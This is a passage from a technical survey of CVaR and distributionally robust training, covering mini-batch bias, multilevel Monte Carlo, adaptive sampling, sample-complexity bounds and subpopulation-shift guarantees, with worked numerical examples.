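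5. Go back to step 2. At the end, output the average of all the θ values.

At α = 0.05, η rises by 19δ when an example's loss exceeds it and falls by δ otherwise. These changes balance when one loss in twenty exceeds η, so η drifts towards VaR. With a mini-batch, η moves by the average change over the batch.

In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) explain why this method is unreliable. Once η is near VaR, only about a share α of a batch contributes to the model's gradient, and the formula multiplies those contributions by 1/α. At α = 0.01, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no tail examples. In their deep-learning experiments, the method usually caused numerical overflow at the learning rates that worked for ERM. With smaller rates, it never exceeded 70% training accuracy, while ERM reached 85% in 9 epochs (passes through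 the data).

An inaccurate threshold makes the problem worse. Let G be the largest gradient norm of any single example. If a share s of examples exceeds η, the mean squared norm of the one-example gradient can reach sG²/α². This bound is G²/α when η equals VaR, but G²/α² when η is so low that every example exceeds it.

*Safe Start* (2026) tests how much the starting threshold matters in a portfolio problem whose minimum CVaR is known to be 2.783. A run succeeds if its final CVaR is within 5% of that value. Over 100 random seeds per configuration, no run succeeded from the threshold that the paper classes as unsafe. Runs from the safe threshold succeeded only when the method also sampled extreme losses more often to reduce the variance.

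### The worst share of each batch

The mini-batch method computes CVaR on each batch as if the batch were the whole dataset:

1. Draw n random examples and compute their losses.
2. Starting with the largest loss, give each example a weight of 1/(αn) until the weights add up to 1. The last example to receive any weight gets what is left, and the others get zero.
3. Add up the examples' gradients, multiplied by these weights.
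4. Move θ against the result and go back to step 1.

The weights depend on θ, but one can treat them as constants when differentiating. They already maximise the weighted loss, so small changes in them have no first-order effect.

For example, a model might predict the same value θ for every case, with the absolute error as its loss. Currently θ is 10, and a batch contains the outcomes 15, 12.2, 9.1, 9.4, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.8, 9.9 and 9.9, whose errors are the ten losses of the running example. At α = 0.25, the weights are 0.4 for the outcomes 15 and 12.2 and 0.2 for the outcome 9.1. Raising θ reduces the error on the first two and increases it on the third, so the gradient is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises to 10.3. An ERM step on the same batch would lower θ, because eight of the ten outcomes are below 10.

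| | θ | Mean loss | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 10.0 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| After a CVaR step | 10.3 | 1.18 | 2.88 |
| After an ERM step | 9.7 | 0.94 | 3.24 |

The joint method with η = 0.5 would give each of the four losses above 0.5 a weight of 0.4, for a total of 1.6. With η = 2.5, the total would be 0.4. In the mini-batch method, the weights always sum to 1, so the gradient norm never exceeds G. Levy and colleagues point out that Kawaguchi and Lu had proposed essentially the same algorithm without relating it to CVaR.

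### Why small batches underestimate CVaR

The method's weakness is bias: its gradient is not, on average, the gradient of CVaR. For each batch, it chooses the threshold that gives that batch the lowest value of G(η) = η + average excess/α. If all batches had to use the same threshold, the average value could only be higher or equal. Therefore

average over batches of [min over η of G_batch(η)] ≤ min over η of [average over batches of G_batch(η)] = CVaR.

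The left-hand side is what the mini-batch method actually minimises. If we treat the ten losses as the whole population and draw batches from it with replacement, the average batch CVaR at α = 0.2 is:

| Batch size | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 | Exact CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average batch CVaR | 1.00 | 2.85 | 3.13 | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.60 |

With a batch of one, the method minimises the mean loss, which is the same as ERM. In a batch of five, all the weight goes to the largest loss. A loss outside the tail can be the largest in a small batch, so the average weights decrease gradually instead of dropping to zero at the edge of the tail. The losses 5.0, 2.2, 0.9 and 0.6 receive average weights of 4.10, 2.63, 1.60 and 0.90, whereas exact CVaR gives them 5, 5, 0 and 0.

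These average weights depend only on an example's rank, which makes the surrogate a spectral risk measure, a fixed mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops a solver for such measures. They are difficult to optimise because sorting makes each example's weight depend on all the other losses and creates kinks where two examples swap ranks. The solver works with a dual form of the problem and handles the ordering with an algorithm that merges neighbouring values when they are out of order.

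Levy and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and B, the bias is at most of order B/√(αn), and the variance of the gradient is at most of order G²/(αn). Both bounds shrink as αn, the expected number of tail examples in a batch, grows. The bias bound cannot be improved in general, but the bias falls as fast as 1/n if the sorted losses do not jump near VaR. In the ten-loss population, they jump from 0.9 to 2.2 exactly at α = 0.2, and at this α, increasing the batch size from 50 to 500 reduces the bias only from 0.15 to 0.05.

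When the batch size n is at most 1/α, the method uses only the largest loss in each batch. With batches of ten, for example, α = 0.1 and α = 0.001 give the same algorithm.

### Random batch sizes

Guaranteeing a small bias for any loss distribution requires batches of order 1/(αε²), where ε is the acceptable gap between the final objective and its minimum. Processing such a batch at every step takes a lot of computation. Levy and colleagues avoid most of this computation with multilevel Monte Carlo, which uses small batches most of the time and occasionally a large one to correct the small batches' bias.

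Let g(S) be the mini-batch gradient on a set S of examples. The method draws a level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to a maximum. It then draws 2^J · n₀ examples and splits them into halves S′ and S″. The correction is

D = g(S′ and S″ together) − (g(S′) + g(S″))/2,

and the estimate is the gradient on the first n₀ examples plus D divided by the probability of the level drawn. On average, D is the change in the gradient when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely each level occurs, so the expected corrections add up to the whole difference between a batch of n₀ and the largest batch.

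The same calculation works for the value of CVaR. Suppose α = 0.2, the sample is the ten losses, and one half contains both 5.0 and 2.2, while the largest loss in the other half is 0.9. The CVaRs of the halves are 5.0 and 0.9, which average 2.95. The CVaR of all ten losses is 3.60, so the estimated benefit of doubling the batch is 0.65 for this draw. The average benefit over all draws is 3.13 − 2.85 = 0.28, from the table of batch sizes.

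With n₀ = 10 and ten levels, the estimate has the same bias as one from a batch of 10,240 but needs only 110 examples on average. Its variance is higher, however. A correction at level j has a mean square of order 1/(α · 2^j · n₀), occurs with probability about 2^(−j) and is multiplied by about 2^j. Each level therefore adds about 1/(αn₀) to the variance, so the total grows with the number of levels.

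### Smoothing the weights

CVaR weights can jump between 0 and 1/α when two examples swap places at the edge of the tail. Accelerated gradient methods, which use momentum to converge in fewer steps, need an objective whose gradient changes gradually. Levy and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reweighted loss and keep the upper limit on each weight. The worst-case weights become

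L = min(1/α, exp((ℓ − η)/λ)),

with η chosen so that they average 1. For the ten losses at α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the two largest get weights of 5 and 4.06, the third gets 0.30, and the others get less. With weights of at most 1/α this divergence cannot exceed log(1/α), so the smoothed objective is below CVaR by at most λ log(1/α). One can make this error as small as needed by reducing λ, but the gradient then changes more abruptly.

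Another penalty makes the weight follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1/α. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) attributes this penalty to Jin and colleagues. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) obtains weights of this kind for models whose predicted costs feed into a later decision. Training multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the example's loss, so existing code needs little change.

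Too much smoothing changes the problem. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) compares a stochastic gradient method with a standard CVaR solver on portfolio data. The two agree on CVaR to four decimal places in three tests. A "smooth CVaR" objective had a higher annual return in one test, 12.8% against 9.9%, but its CVaR was 0.0305 instead of 0.0229. In another test, its CVaR was 0.0686 instead of 0.0190, and it lost 36% a year instead of 3%. The paper recommends such variants because they do better on some metrics, but these figures give little reason to use them if the aim is to limit tail losses.

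### How many gradients each method needs

Levy and colleagues count the single-example gradients each method needs to get within ε of the minimum, assuming convex losses with bounded values and gradients. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and N is the number of training examples. By the same count, ERM needs ε⁻² gradients.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square penalty λ | Chi-square constraint ρ |
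|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch at every step | Nε⁻² | Nε⁻² | Nε⁻² |
| Joint method | α⁻²ε⁻² | λ⁻²ε⁻² | no guarantee |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | α⁻¹ε⁻² | λ⁻¹ε⁻² | ρε⁻³ |
| Lower bound for any method | α⁻¹ε⁻² | λ⁻¹ε⁻² | ρε⁻² |

At α = 0.02, the factor in front of ε⁻² is 2,500 for the joint method and 50 for multilevel Monte Carlo. The plain mini-batch method matches multilevel Monte Carlo's α⁻¹ε⁻² rate if the loss is smooth and its distribution has no jump near VaR. Without these conditions, its guarantee is only α⁻¹ε⁻⁴, because it may need very large batches at every step.

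The lower bound for CVaR comes from two populations that differ only in the probability of a rare bad case, which is α + δ in one and α − δ in the other. The best model differs between them, and choosing the wrong one raises the CVaR by an amount of order δ/α. Any algorithm needs about α/δ² examples to tell the populations apart. Setting δ = αε makes this number 1/(αε²). The argument holds even for a model with a single parameter, so no better use of the gradients can avoid the factor 1/α.

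### Why the chi-square constraint is harder than the penalty

A chi-square penalty fixes λ, the coefficient on the divergence, in advance. The worst-case weight is then (ℓ − η)₊/λ, so a small change in one loss has a limited effect on the weights. A constraint fixes the radius ρ instead, so λ depends on the losses. If all the losses shrink by a factor of 100, λ does too. The weights stay the same, but they become 100 times as sensitive to a given change in a loss.

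Under CVaR or the penalty, raising one loss in a batch can only lower the other examples' weights or leave them unchanged. The variance proof by Levy and colleagues depends on this property, which the constraint lacks. In a batch with one loss of 0, eight of 10 and one of 11, the constraint with ρ = 0.02 gives the hardest example a weight of 1.12. If the loss of 0 rises to 10, the spread of the losses falls, λ falls with it, and the hardest example's weight rises to 1.60. Levy and colleagues show that, under the constraint, for every batch size there is a problem in which the variance of the gradient stays at least of order ρ, so larger batches do not reliably reduce it.

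Treating λ as another variable in the joint method does not solve the problem either, since the formula divides by λ and becomes unstable when λ is small. Namkoong and Duchi had already found that this version fails to converge in practice. Levy and colleagues instead divide the plausible values of λ into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, run multilevel Monte Carlo on each and keep the best result. This requires ρε⁻³ gradients, and it is not known whether a better method could reach the lower bound of ρε⁻². Levy and colleagues suggest that developers, who rarely know the right ρ anyway, tune λ directly on validation data.

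### Experiments on digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested these methods on two image datasets. The first combined 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with 600 typed digits. The second was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In both cases they trained only a linear classifier, on features from a fixed neural network. The network used for the digits had been trained without typed ones. The table gives the number of epochs needed to get within 2% of the lowest value found for the training objective, using the best batch size between 50 and 5,000.

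| Dataset and objective | Mini-batch | Full batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR with α = 0.02 | 115 | 1,035 | 9 |
| Digits, chi-square constraint with ρ = 1 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 |
| Digits, chi-square penalty with λ = 0.05 | 104 | 1,680 | 16 |
| ImageNet, CVaR with α = 0.1 | 9 | 245 | 27 |
| ImageNet, chi-square constraint with ρ = 1 | 5 | 160 | 32 |
| ImageNet, chi-square penalty with λ = 0.4 | 5 | 180 | 36 |

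An epoch is always N gradient evaluations, so mini-batches needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations. On ImageNet with the penalty, batches of 5,000 cut the training time from 380 minutes to 16.5.

On ImageNet, batches of ten came within 2% for all three objectives, although CVaR took 20 epochs instead of 9. This supports the paper's description of the error from small batches as negligible even at a batch size of ten. On the digits, however, batches of ten never came within 2% for the chi-square penalty, and batches of 50 never did for the constraint. A batch size of 50 is a safer minimum for CVaR at these tail fractions.

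Small batches worked better than the worst-case theory predicts. Levy and colleagues investigated why and found that the average batch objective was far below the true one, as the theory says, but that both had nearly the same minimiser. This is probably because the bias is almost the same for all models, so it lowers the objective without changing its minimiser. Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias but was slower because of its variance. With the penalty, it did not come within 2% on either dataset in the time allowed.

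They also compared the mini-batch and joint methods on the digits, with tail fractions α between 0.02 and 0.0002 and batches of 500. The two performed about equally at the larger values of α, but the joint method fell further behind as α decreased.

The effect on the hardest groups was larger for the loss than for accuracy:

| Change relative to ERM | Digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Group measured | worst pair of digit and type, usually the typed 9 | ten worst classes |
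| Loss in that group | 17.5% to 27% lower | 5% to 10% lower |
| Accuracy in that group | slightly higher | about 4 points higher |
| Average loss | slightly higher | up to 10% higher |
| Average accuracy | no visible change | about 1 point lower |

The subpopulation guarantee does not explain these gains. At α = 0.02 it covers groups that make up at least 2% of the data, but all the typed digits make up only 1%. For ImageNet, α was 0.1, so the guarantee covers groups of at least 10%, but ten classes make up only about 1% of the data. The training also relied partly on group labels, because Levy and colleagues used performance on the worst groups to choose α, ρ and λ. They expect methods that target known groups directly to do better.

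### Sampling hard examples more often

Both basic methods draw examples uniformly and then discard most of them. Ada-CVaR, an algorithm by Curi and colleagues, instead changes how often each example is drawn. It treats training as a game between a learner, which lowers the loss, and a sampler, which looks for hard examples. The sampler starts with equal probabilities. It draws an example, the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on it, and the sampler then raises the example's weight by a factor that grows with its loss. This factor is larger for examples that are rarely drawn, to compensate for how seldom their losses are observed. A procedure for drawing random subsets of αN examples keeps every probability at or below 1/(αN), the limit in the CVaR set. Because hard examples are drawn more often, the learner does not need to multiply their gradients by 1/α.

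In the deep-learning experiments, Ada-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy in 7 epochs, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed version of the joint method. For convex losses, however, its guarantee requires about N log N/ε² steps, which is no better than using the full dataset at every step. Levy and colleagues add that the guarantee covers an exact sampling scheme that takes too much computation to run, not the approximation used in practice.

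Their own experiments with a related sampler show when the dependence on N matters. The sampler was faster than the mini-batch method on the digits, where the model soon misclassified only about 100 training examples, leaving few hard cases to track. On ImageNet, with more than 100,000 misclassified examples, it was much slower. The sampler was also harder to tune, because setting its learning rate too high led to a poor solution instead of visible divergence.

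Adaptive sampling can also get stuck on the wrong tail, because an example given zero probability is never drawn again, even if it becomes hard. In *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026) prevent this with a penalty that keeps every weight strictly between 0 and 1/α. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the model to a smoothed CVaR objective, using examples drawn from the current weights, and moving the weights closer to the tail. They prove that it converges for convex losses. However, each round requires solving a full optimisation problem, so the number of rounds does not measure the total computation.

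### Low CVaR with poor predictions

Curi and colleagues compared Ada-CVaR with the joint method and ERM on linear models and on neural networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the image tasks, Ada-CVaR matched ERM's accuracy and had a lower CVaR. The joint method had an even lower CVaR in linear classification and on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was poor because its models gave all labels nearly equal probability.

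They blame the joint method's failures on noisy gradients. That is consistent with its slow training but does not fully account for its poor accuracy, since it reached a lower value of the objective than Ada-CVaR. Nearly equal probabilities can be optimal for the CVaR objective. With two labels, a classifier that always gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every example, so its CVaR is 0.69 at any α. Another classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 98% of examples and 0.01 on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.10, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 4.6. Ada-CVaR starts from the ERM objective and shifts gradually towards the tail, which may be why it kept its accuracy. A developer should therefore monitor accuracy as well as CVaR, and choose a larger α if the predictions become uninformative.

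### Models with non-convex losses

The convergence guarantees of Levy and colleagues assume convex losses, so they do not extend to neural networks. Their bounds on bias and variance still apply to neural networks because they concern the losses and gradients at a fixed θ. Curi and colleagues assume that the learner can nearly solve a weighted ERM problem at each step. Doing so is intractable in general for non-convex losses, although stochastic gradient descent often finds good solutions in practice.

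Two recent papers address parts of this gap. *Lower- and upper-C² integrands* (2026) includes the joint problem in θ and η in a class of non-convex stochastic problems with enough structure to analyse. *Non-asymptotic analysis of SGLD with discontinuous stochastic gradients* (2026) studies Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at each step and so can escape poor local minima. Its analysis allows the gradient to jump, as the joint method's does when a loss crosses η. The paper applies the analysis to portfolio problems, which have far fewer parameters than a modern neural network.

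## How many examples does tail-focused training need?

Training minimises CVaR on a sample, but the aim is a low CVaR in the population P that the sample came from. Statisticians usually use "generalisation" to mean this step from sample to population. In work on distribution shift, it also means good performance under a different distribution Q. If the uncertainty set around P contains Q, the worst-case loss over that set bounds the loss under Q. But training minimises only the worst case around the sample, so a guarantee for Q also requires enough data from P.

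### About αn useful examples

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the CVaR of a sample is the average of its ten largest losses. The other 990 losses don't affect this average as long as they stay smaller than those ten. The number of examples in the sample that come from the worst 1% of the population is random, usually between 4 and 16.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out for a fixed model with a continuous loss distribution. Let T be the mean and s the standard deviation of the excess over VaR within the tail. In a large sample, a small error in the threshold hardly matters, because G(η) is flat at its minimum. The sample CVaR therefore behaves like VaR plus the average of (ℓ − VaR)₊/α over n examples, and its variance is about

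(s² + (1 − α)T²)/(αn).

So αn replaces the n in the variance of an ordinary mean. The T² term arises because the number of tail examples varies from sample to sample.

Suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which T and s are both 1 at every α. The CVaR at α = 0.01 is then 5.61. With 1,000 examples, its standard error is 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the mean loss. Estimating this CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 200,000 examples. The sample CVaR is also too low on average, for the same reason that mini-batches underestimate CVaR.

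Training makes CVaR harder to estimate because it selects the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample. This favours models whose hard cases happen to be missing from the data. A guarantee for the selected model therefore usually has to bound the error for all candidate models at once.

### Losses that the sample misses

Duchi and Namkoong give such a guarantee for DRO over Cressie-Read balls with 1 < k < ∞. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and M and changes gradually with the model's d parameters, which stay within a bounded region. Let c stand for c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), the worst-case loss of the trained model exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

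60 · c² · max(2, c/(c − 1)) · M · (1/k + √(t + 2d log(2n))) · n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)).

The bound's constants are very large, so only its dependence on n is informative. For a model with ten parameters, k = 2, ρ = 2 and t = 3, the bound falls below M only at about 150 million examples.

For k ≥ 2, the conjugate order k\* is at most 2 and the error falls as 1/√n, as in ordinary training. For k below 2, the error falls more slowly. At k = 1.5, for example, k\* is 3 and the error falls as n^(−1/3). As k approaches 1, k\* goes to infinity and the exponent goes to zero.

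Duchi and Namkoong also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no other training method can improve on that exponent for every population. Their proof uses a loss that is M with a small probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose that probability is either 0 or 1/n. If it is 1/n, a sample of n examples still has about a 37% chance of containing only zeros. A sample of zeros could therefore come from either population, but the worst-case objective is 0 in the first and roughly c · M · n^(−1/k\*) in the second. Any estimate based on such a sample is wrong by at least half that amount for one of the two populations. The same difficulty arises when choosing between a model with a rare large loss and one with a small loss on every case.

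The table shows how much a missed loss of size 1 can matter. Each radius corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.2, so each ball is just large enough to contain the CVaR set.

| Objective | k\* | Worst case if P(ℓ = 1) = 1/1,000 | Worst case if P(ℓ = 1) = 1/1,000,000 | Rate for bounded losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | ∞ | 0.32 | 0.15 | no faster than 1/log n |
| k = 1.5 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.012 | n^(−1/3) |
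| Chi-square (k = 2) | 2 | 0.064 | 0.0020 | n^(−1/2) |
| k = 4 | 4/3 | 0.019 | 0.00011 | n^(−1/2) |
| CVaR | 1 | 0.005 | 0.000005 | n^(−1/2) |

Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for the last three objectives and 1,000 times as much for k = 1.5. Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the weight on a rare loss depends on the logarithm of its probability, so 1,000 times as much data only halves the effect of a missed loss.

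These rates describe the worst population for each sample size, and in the lower bound the rare loss becomes rarer as n grows. In a fixed population its probability stays the same, so a loss with probability 1/1,000 will appear about 100 times in a sample of 100,000. Duchi and Namkoong show that for a fixed population the parameters converge at the usual 1/√n rate, even for k between 1 and 2. This requires a unique best model, a smooth objective with positive curvature at its minimum, and enough finite moments. At k = 1.5, the loss needs a finite sixth moment. The theorem also requires a positive optimal λ in the general dual, so it does not cover CVaR, for which the optimal λ is 0.

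### How the cost depends on α

CVaR keeps the 1/√n rate because it limits every weight to 1/α. If the sample misses a loss of size M that occurs with probability 1/n, that loss can add at most M/(αn) to the objective. This is less than the ordinary sampling error of about M/√(αn) once the tail contains more than one example.

This does not follow from letting k go to infinity in the guarantee for finite k, because that guarantee requires n to be at least k. The limit would also give a poor constant, since c_k(ρ) tends to 1/α at a radius matched to α, and its square contributes a factor of 1/α².

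The lower bound does carry over. Its second part uses a loss that equals M with probability close to the tail fraction that matches the radius. When the probability is above that fraction, the ball contains the distribution with all its weight on M, so the objective equals M. The objective falls steeply as the probability drops below it. As k grows with the matched tail fraction fixed at α, this part of the bound tends to about 0.04 · M · √((1 − α)/(αn)). Levy and colleagues' lower bound of order 1/(αε²) examples for an error of ε has the same dependence on α and n.

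Published upper bounds for CVaR do not all reach this order. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, compare several of them. A bound by Lee and colleagues for the model with the lowest sample CVaR has a factor of 1/α. One by Mhammedi and colleagues, which holds for models drawn at random from a learned distribution, has a leading error of order

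√(sample CVaR · K/(αn)) + K/(αn),

where K measures how far that distribution has moved from one chosen before training. Its main term depends on α only through αn, and it vanishes if the sample CVaR is zero.

How the error depends on α matters when α is small. For losses between 0 and 1, and ignoring other constants, reducing the error to 0.1 at α = 0.01 takes 10,000 examples if the error is 1/√(αn), a million if it is 1/(α√n), and ten billion if it is 1/(α²√n).

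For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, Futami and Fujisawa bound the average error by √(π/(2n))/α. At n = 1,000 and α = 0.01 this bound is 4.0, although the error cannot exceed 1. The factor 1/α arises because their proof controls the error at all thresholds simultaneously, but controlling it at VaR is enough. The sample objective at VaR has an average error of at most 1/√(αn), and the sample CVaR never exceeds that objective. On average, the sample CVaR falls short of the true CVaR by no more than this error plus the bias, which Levy and colleagues bound by the same order. The error bound for a fixed model and bounded losses therefore scales as 1/√(αn).

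### Heavy-tailed, dependent and contaminated data

Many losses have no upper limit. The negative logarithm of a predicted probability is one example. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the mean of ℓ^p is at most M for every candidate model, for some p between 1 and 2. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model with the lowest sample CVaR has an excess CVaR of at most order

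(M^(1/p)/α) · ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^((p−1)/p),

where d is now the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. At p = 2 the error falls as 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. At p = 1.5 this takes 8 times the data, and at p = 1.2 it takes 64 times. They also give a lower bound with the same dependence on n and α, up to logarithms.

The factor 1/α here is consistent with an effective sample size of αn. If we assume only that the p-th moment is at most M, losses on a share α of the cases can be as large as (M/α)^(1/p). Multiplying this by (αn)^(−(p−1)/p) gives M^(1/p) · n^(−(p−1)/p)/α.

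The guarantee's logarithmic dependence on 1/δ is too optimistic for plain CVaR minimisation. A counterexample with p = 1.5 is a loss that equals (100nM)^(2/3) with probability 0.01/n and 0 otherwise, which makes the mean of ℓ^1.5 exactly M. The sample contains the large loss with a probability of about 1%. When it does, and αn is at least 1, the sample CVaR is too high by at least 21 units, where one unit is M^(2/3) · n^(−1/3)/α. At δ = 0.005, the theorem for a single model bounds the probability of an error above 3.6 units by 0.5%. The average error of a fixed model still has the stated rate in n. Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse a truncated version that caps losses at (Mn)^(1/p). The cap reduces the effect of the rare loss from 21 units to 1, so a high-confidence guarantee is plausible for that version.

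For dependent data, such as successive observations of a market, the bound has n/log n in place of n if the dependence between observations fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. Up to constants, 100,000 dependent observations then give the same bound as about 8,700 independent ones.

Estimating CVaR, unlike estimating an ordinary mean, also requires estimating a threshold, VaR. To isolate the error this adds, Mulumudi and colleagues assume that the probability of a loss within a small distance u of VaR is of order u^κ, with κ ≥ 1. In a sample, the share of losses above a given threshold differs from the true probability by about h = √(log n/n), which can shift the estimated threshold by about h^(1/κ). This shift changes the CVaR estimate by an amount of order only h^(1+1/κ)/α, again because G is flat near its minimum. If the loss has a positive density at VaR, then κ = 1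 and this error is of order log n/(αn), which is usually negligible. If very few losses lie near VaR, κ is large and the error approaches h/α. Even then, when the tail is heavy, the extreme losses remain the main obstacle to estimating CVaR.

The selected model can be less stable than the estimated CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models with different population CVaRs for which adding or removing one observation can reverse their order on the sample. The probability of a reversal is at least of order n^(1−p)/(log n)². The losses in this construction change with n. At p = 1.5 and n = 10,000 the expression is about 0.0001, so such reversals are rare, but their probability declines much more slowly than it would with light tails.

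If an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the data, the bound gains a term of order ε^((p−1)/p)/α, which collecting more data does not remove. At p = 2, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this term is about 2√M, so 1% of bad data can change the estimated CVaR by roughly twice the root-mean-square loss. The estimator splits the data into blocks, caps the excess losses, averages them within each block and takes the median of the averages. Mulumudi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is feasible only for models with few parameters.

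### Measuring how much a model depends on its sample

The guarantees for whole sets of models do not depend on which model the algorithm picks. Futami and Fujisawa instead measure how strongly the trained model depends on its training set. They draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set and which into a validation set. Let I be the mutual information, given the examples, between the coin tosses and the model's predictions on all 2n examples. I is 0 if the predictions carry no information about which examples were in the training set, and it is at most n log 2.

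For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

|average of (validation CVaR − training CVaR)| ≤ min(1/(α√n), 2/√(αn)) · √(2I).

The term 1/(α√n) arises because replacing one example changes CVaR by at most 1/(αn). Treating every example as if it could have that much influence is too pessimistic, since only about αn of them can have the maximum weight at once. Accounting for this gives 2/√(αn), which is smaller when α is below 1/4. A bound on the population CVaR also needs the earlier fixed-model error.

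An experiment tested the bound with logistic regression on flight data, using training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples. The models were trained in the ordinary way, with random noise added to their eight parameters, and CVaR was used only for evaluation. At tail fractions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the bound always exceeded the measured gap, and both shrank as the training set grew. The bound rose as the tail fraction fell, but the measured gap did not rise consistently.

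This result is consistent with the rule that only αn examples are useful. The experiment averaged signed gaps over many samples, which cancelled most of the sampling noise. The remaining gap came from overfitting, and a model with eight parameters does not overfit much on 512 or more examples.

The measured gaps also hardly differed between Cressie-Read objectives with k = 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 4 at ρ = 0.1. The bounds differed substantially, and in the less noisy setting the bound for k = 1.25 was still above 1 at the largest sample size. The squared errors in this experiment cannot exceed 1, and the data were not designed to resemble the rare losses in the lower-bound proof. The slow rates for small k are therefore a risk to plan for when rare large losses are plausible, but they should not be expected on every dataset.

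### What remains unproved for deep networks

None of these results gives a useful guarantee for a large neural network. The parameter-based bound grows with √(d log n/n), which is above 1 whenever the number of parameters, d, exceeds the number of examples, n. Mulumudi and colleagues give a version for truncated CVaR that replaces the parameter count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise, but this version doesn't give a useful guarantee for a network flexible enough to fit random labels either.

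The information bound could be small even for a large network if the network's predictions depended little on the particular sample. If every coin toss can be recovered from the predictions, I equals n log 2 and the bound exceeds 1 at every α, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Estimating I is difficult in practice. Futami and Fujisawa tried to estimate it for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, that predicted blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The training sets had 4,052 to 81,040 examples, and each information estimate came from only 14 training runs. The bound computed from these estimates was far above the measured gap at every sample size, and they call it a proxy because estimation error means it may not be a valid bound. The experiment measured CVaR only at α = 0.8, which averages over most of the data, so it provides little evidence about small tails.

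Most of the guarantees apply to a model that minimises the sample objective, or nearly does. They do not establish whether gradient descent finds such a model for a given deep network. The information bound applies to whatever model the algorithm returns, but it does not show how close that model is to the best one.

A developer can still measure a finished network's CVaR on held-out examples, because once the network is fixed, its number of parameters no longer affects how many examples are needed. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an estimate from 10,000 held-out examples at α = 0.05 has a standard error of at most about 0.045. With unbounded losses, one extreme example can dominate the estimate.

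## Does tail-focused training help when test data differ from training data?

A developer who knows a model's CVaR exactly still knows only an upper limit on its loss after a shift. If the test distribution Q is a subpopulation of P with a share of at least α, then

E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ CVaR_α(θ)

for every model θ. This restates the earlier bound on the mean loss of subpopulations. A change from a population to a part of it is a subpopulation shift.

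CVaR training selects the model with the lowest limit, but another model may still have a lower loss under Q. Let θ_C be the model with the lowest CVaR and θ any rival. Then E_Q[ℓ(θ_C; X)] ≤ CVaR_α(θ_C) ≤ CVaR_α(θ). Subtracting the rival's loss under Q gives

E_Q[ℓ(θ_C; X)] − E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ CVaR_α(θ) − E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)].

The right-hand side is the gap between the rival's CVaR and its actual loss under Q. If the rival is the best model for Q and this gap is zero, CVaR training does as well on Q as any method could. If the gap is large, the CVaR model may do much worse than the rival.

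### A limit far above the group's loss

Suppose a population of 1,000 people includes a group of 200, and two models have these losses:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group members, hard cases | 50 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Group members, other cases | 150 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Everyone else, hard cases | 150 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Everyone else, other cases | 650 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean loss of the group | | 1.50 | 1.95 |
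| CVaR at α = 0.2 | | 3.60 | 3.00 |
| Mean loss of the population | | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The group makes up 20% of the population. Under model A, its mean loss is 1.5, well below the upper bound of 3.6 given by CVaR at 0.2, because only a quarter of the people in the tail belong to the group. Model B does better on the hard cases and worse on the group's other cases. Both models have the same mean loss over the whole population, so ERM does not favour either. CVaR training selects B, which raises the group's mean loss by 30%, to 1.95. The guarantee still holds because this is below B's CVaR of 3.0.

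Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues note that such limits are tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them (*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, 2018). The limit would be exact if every member of the group had a loss of 3.6 and everyone else had a lower loss.

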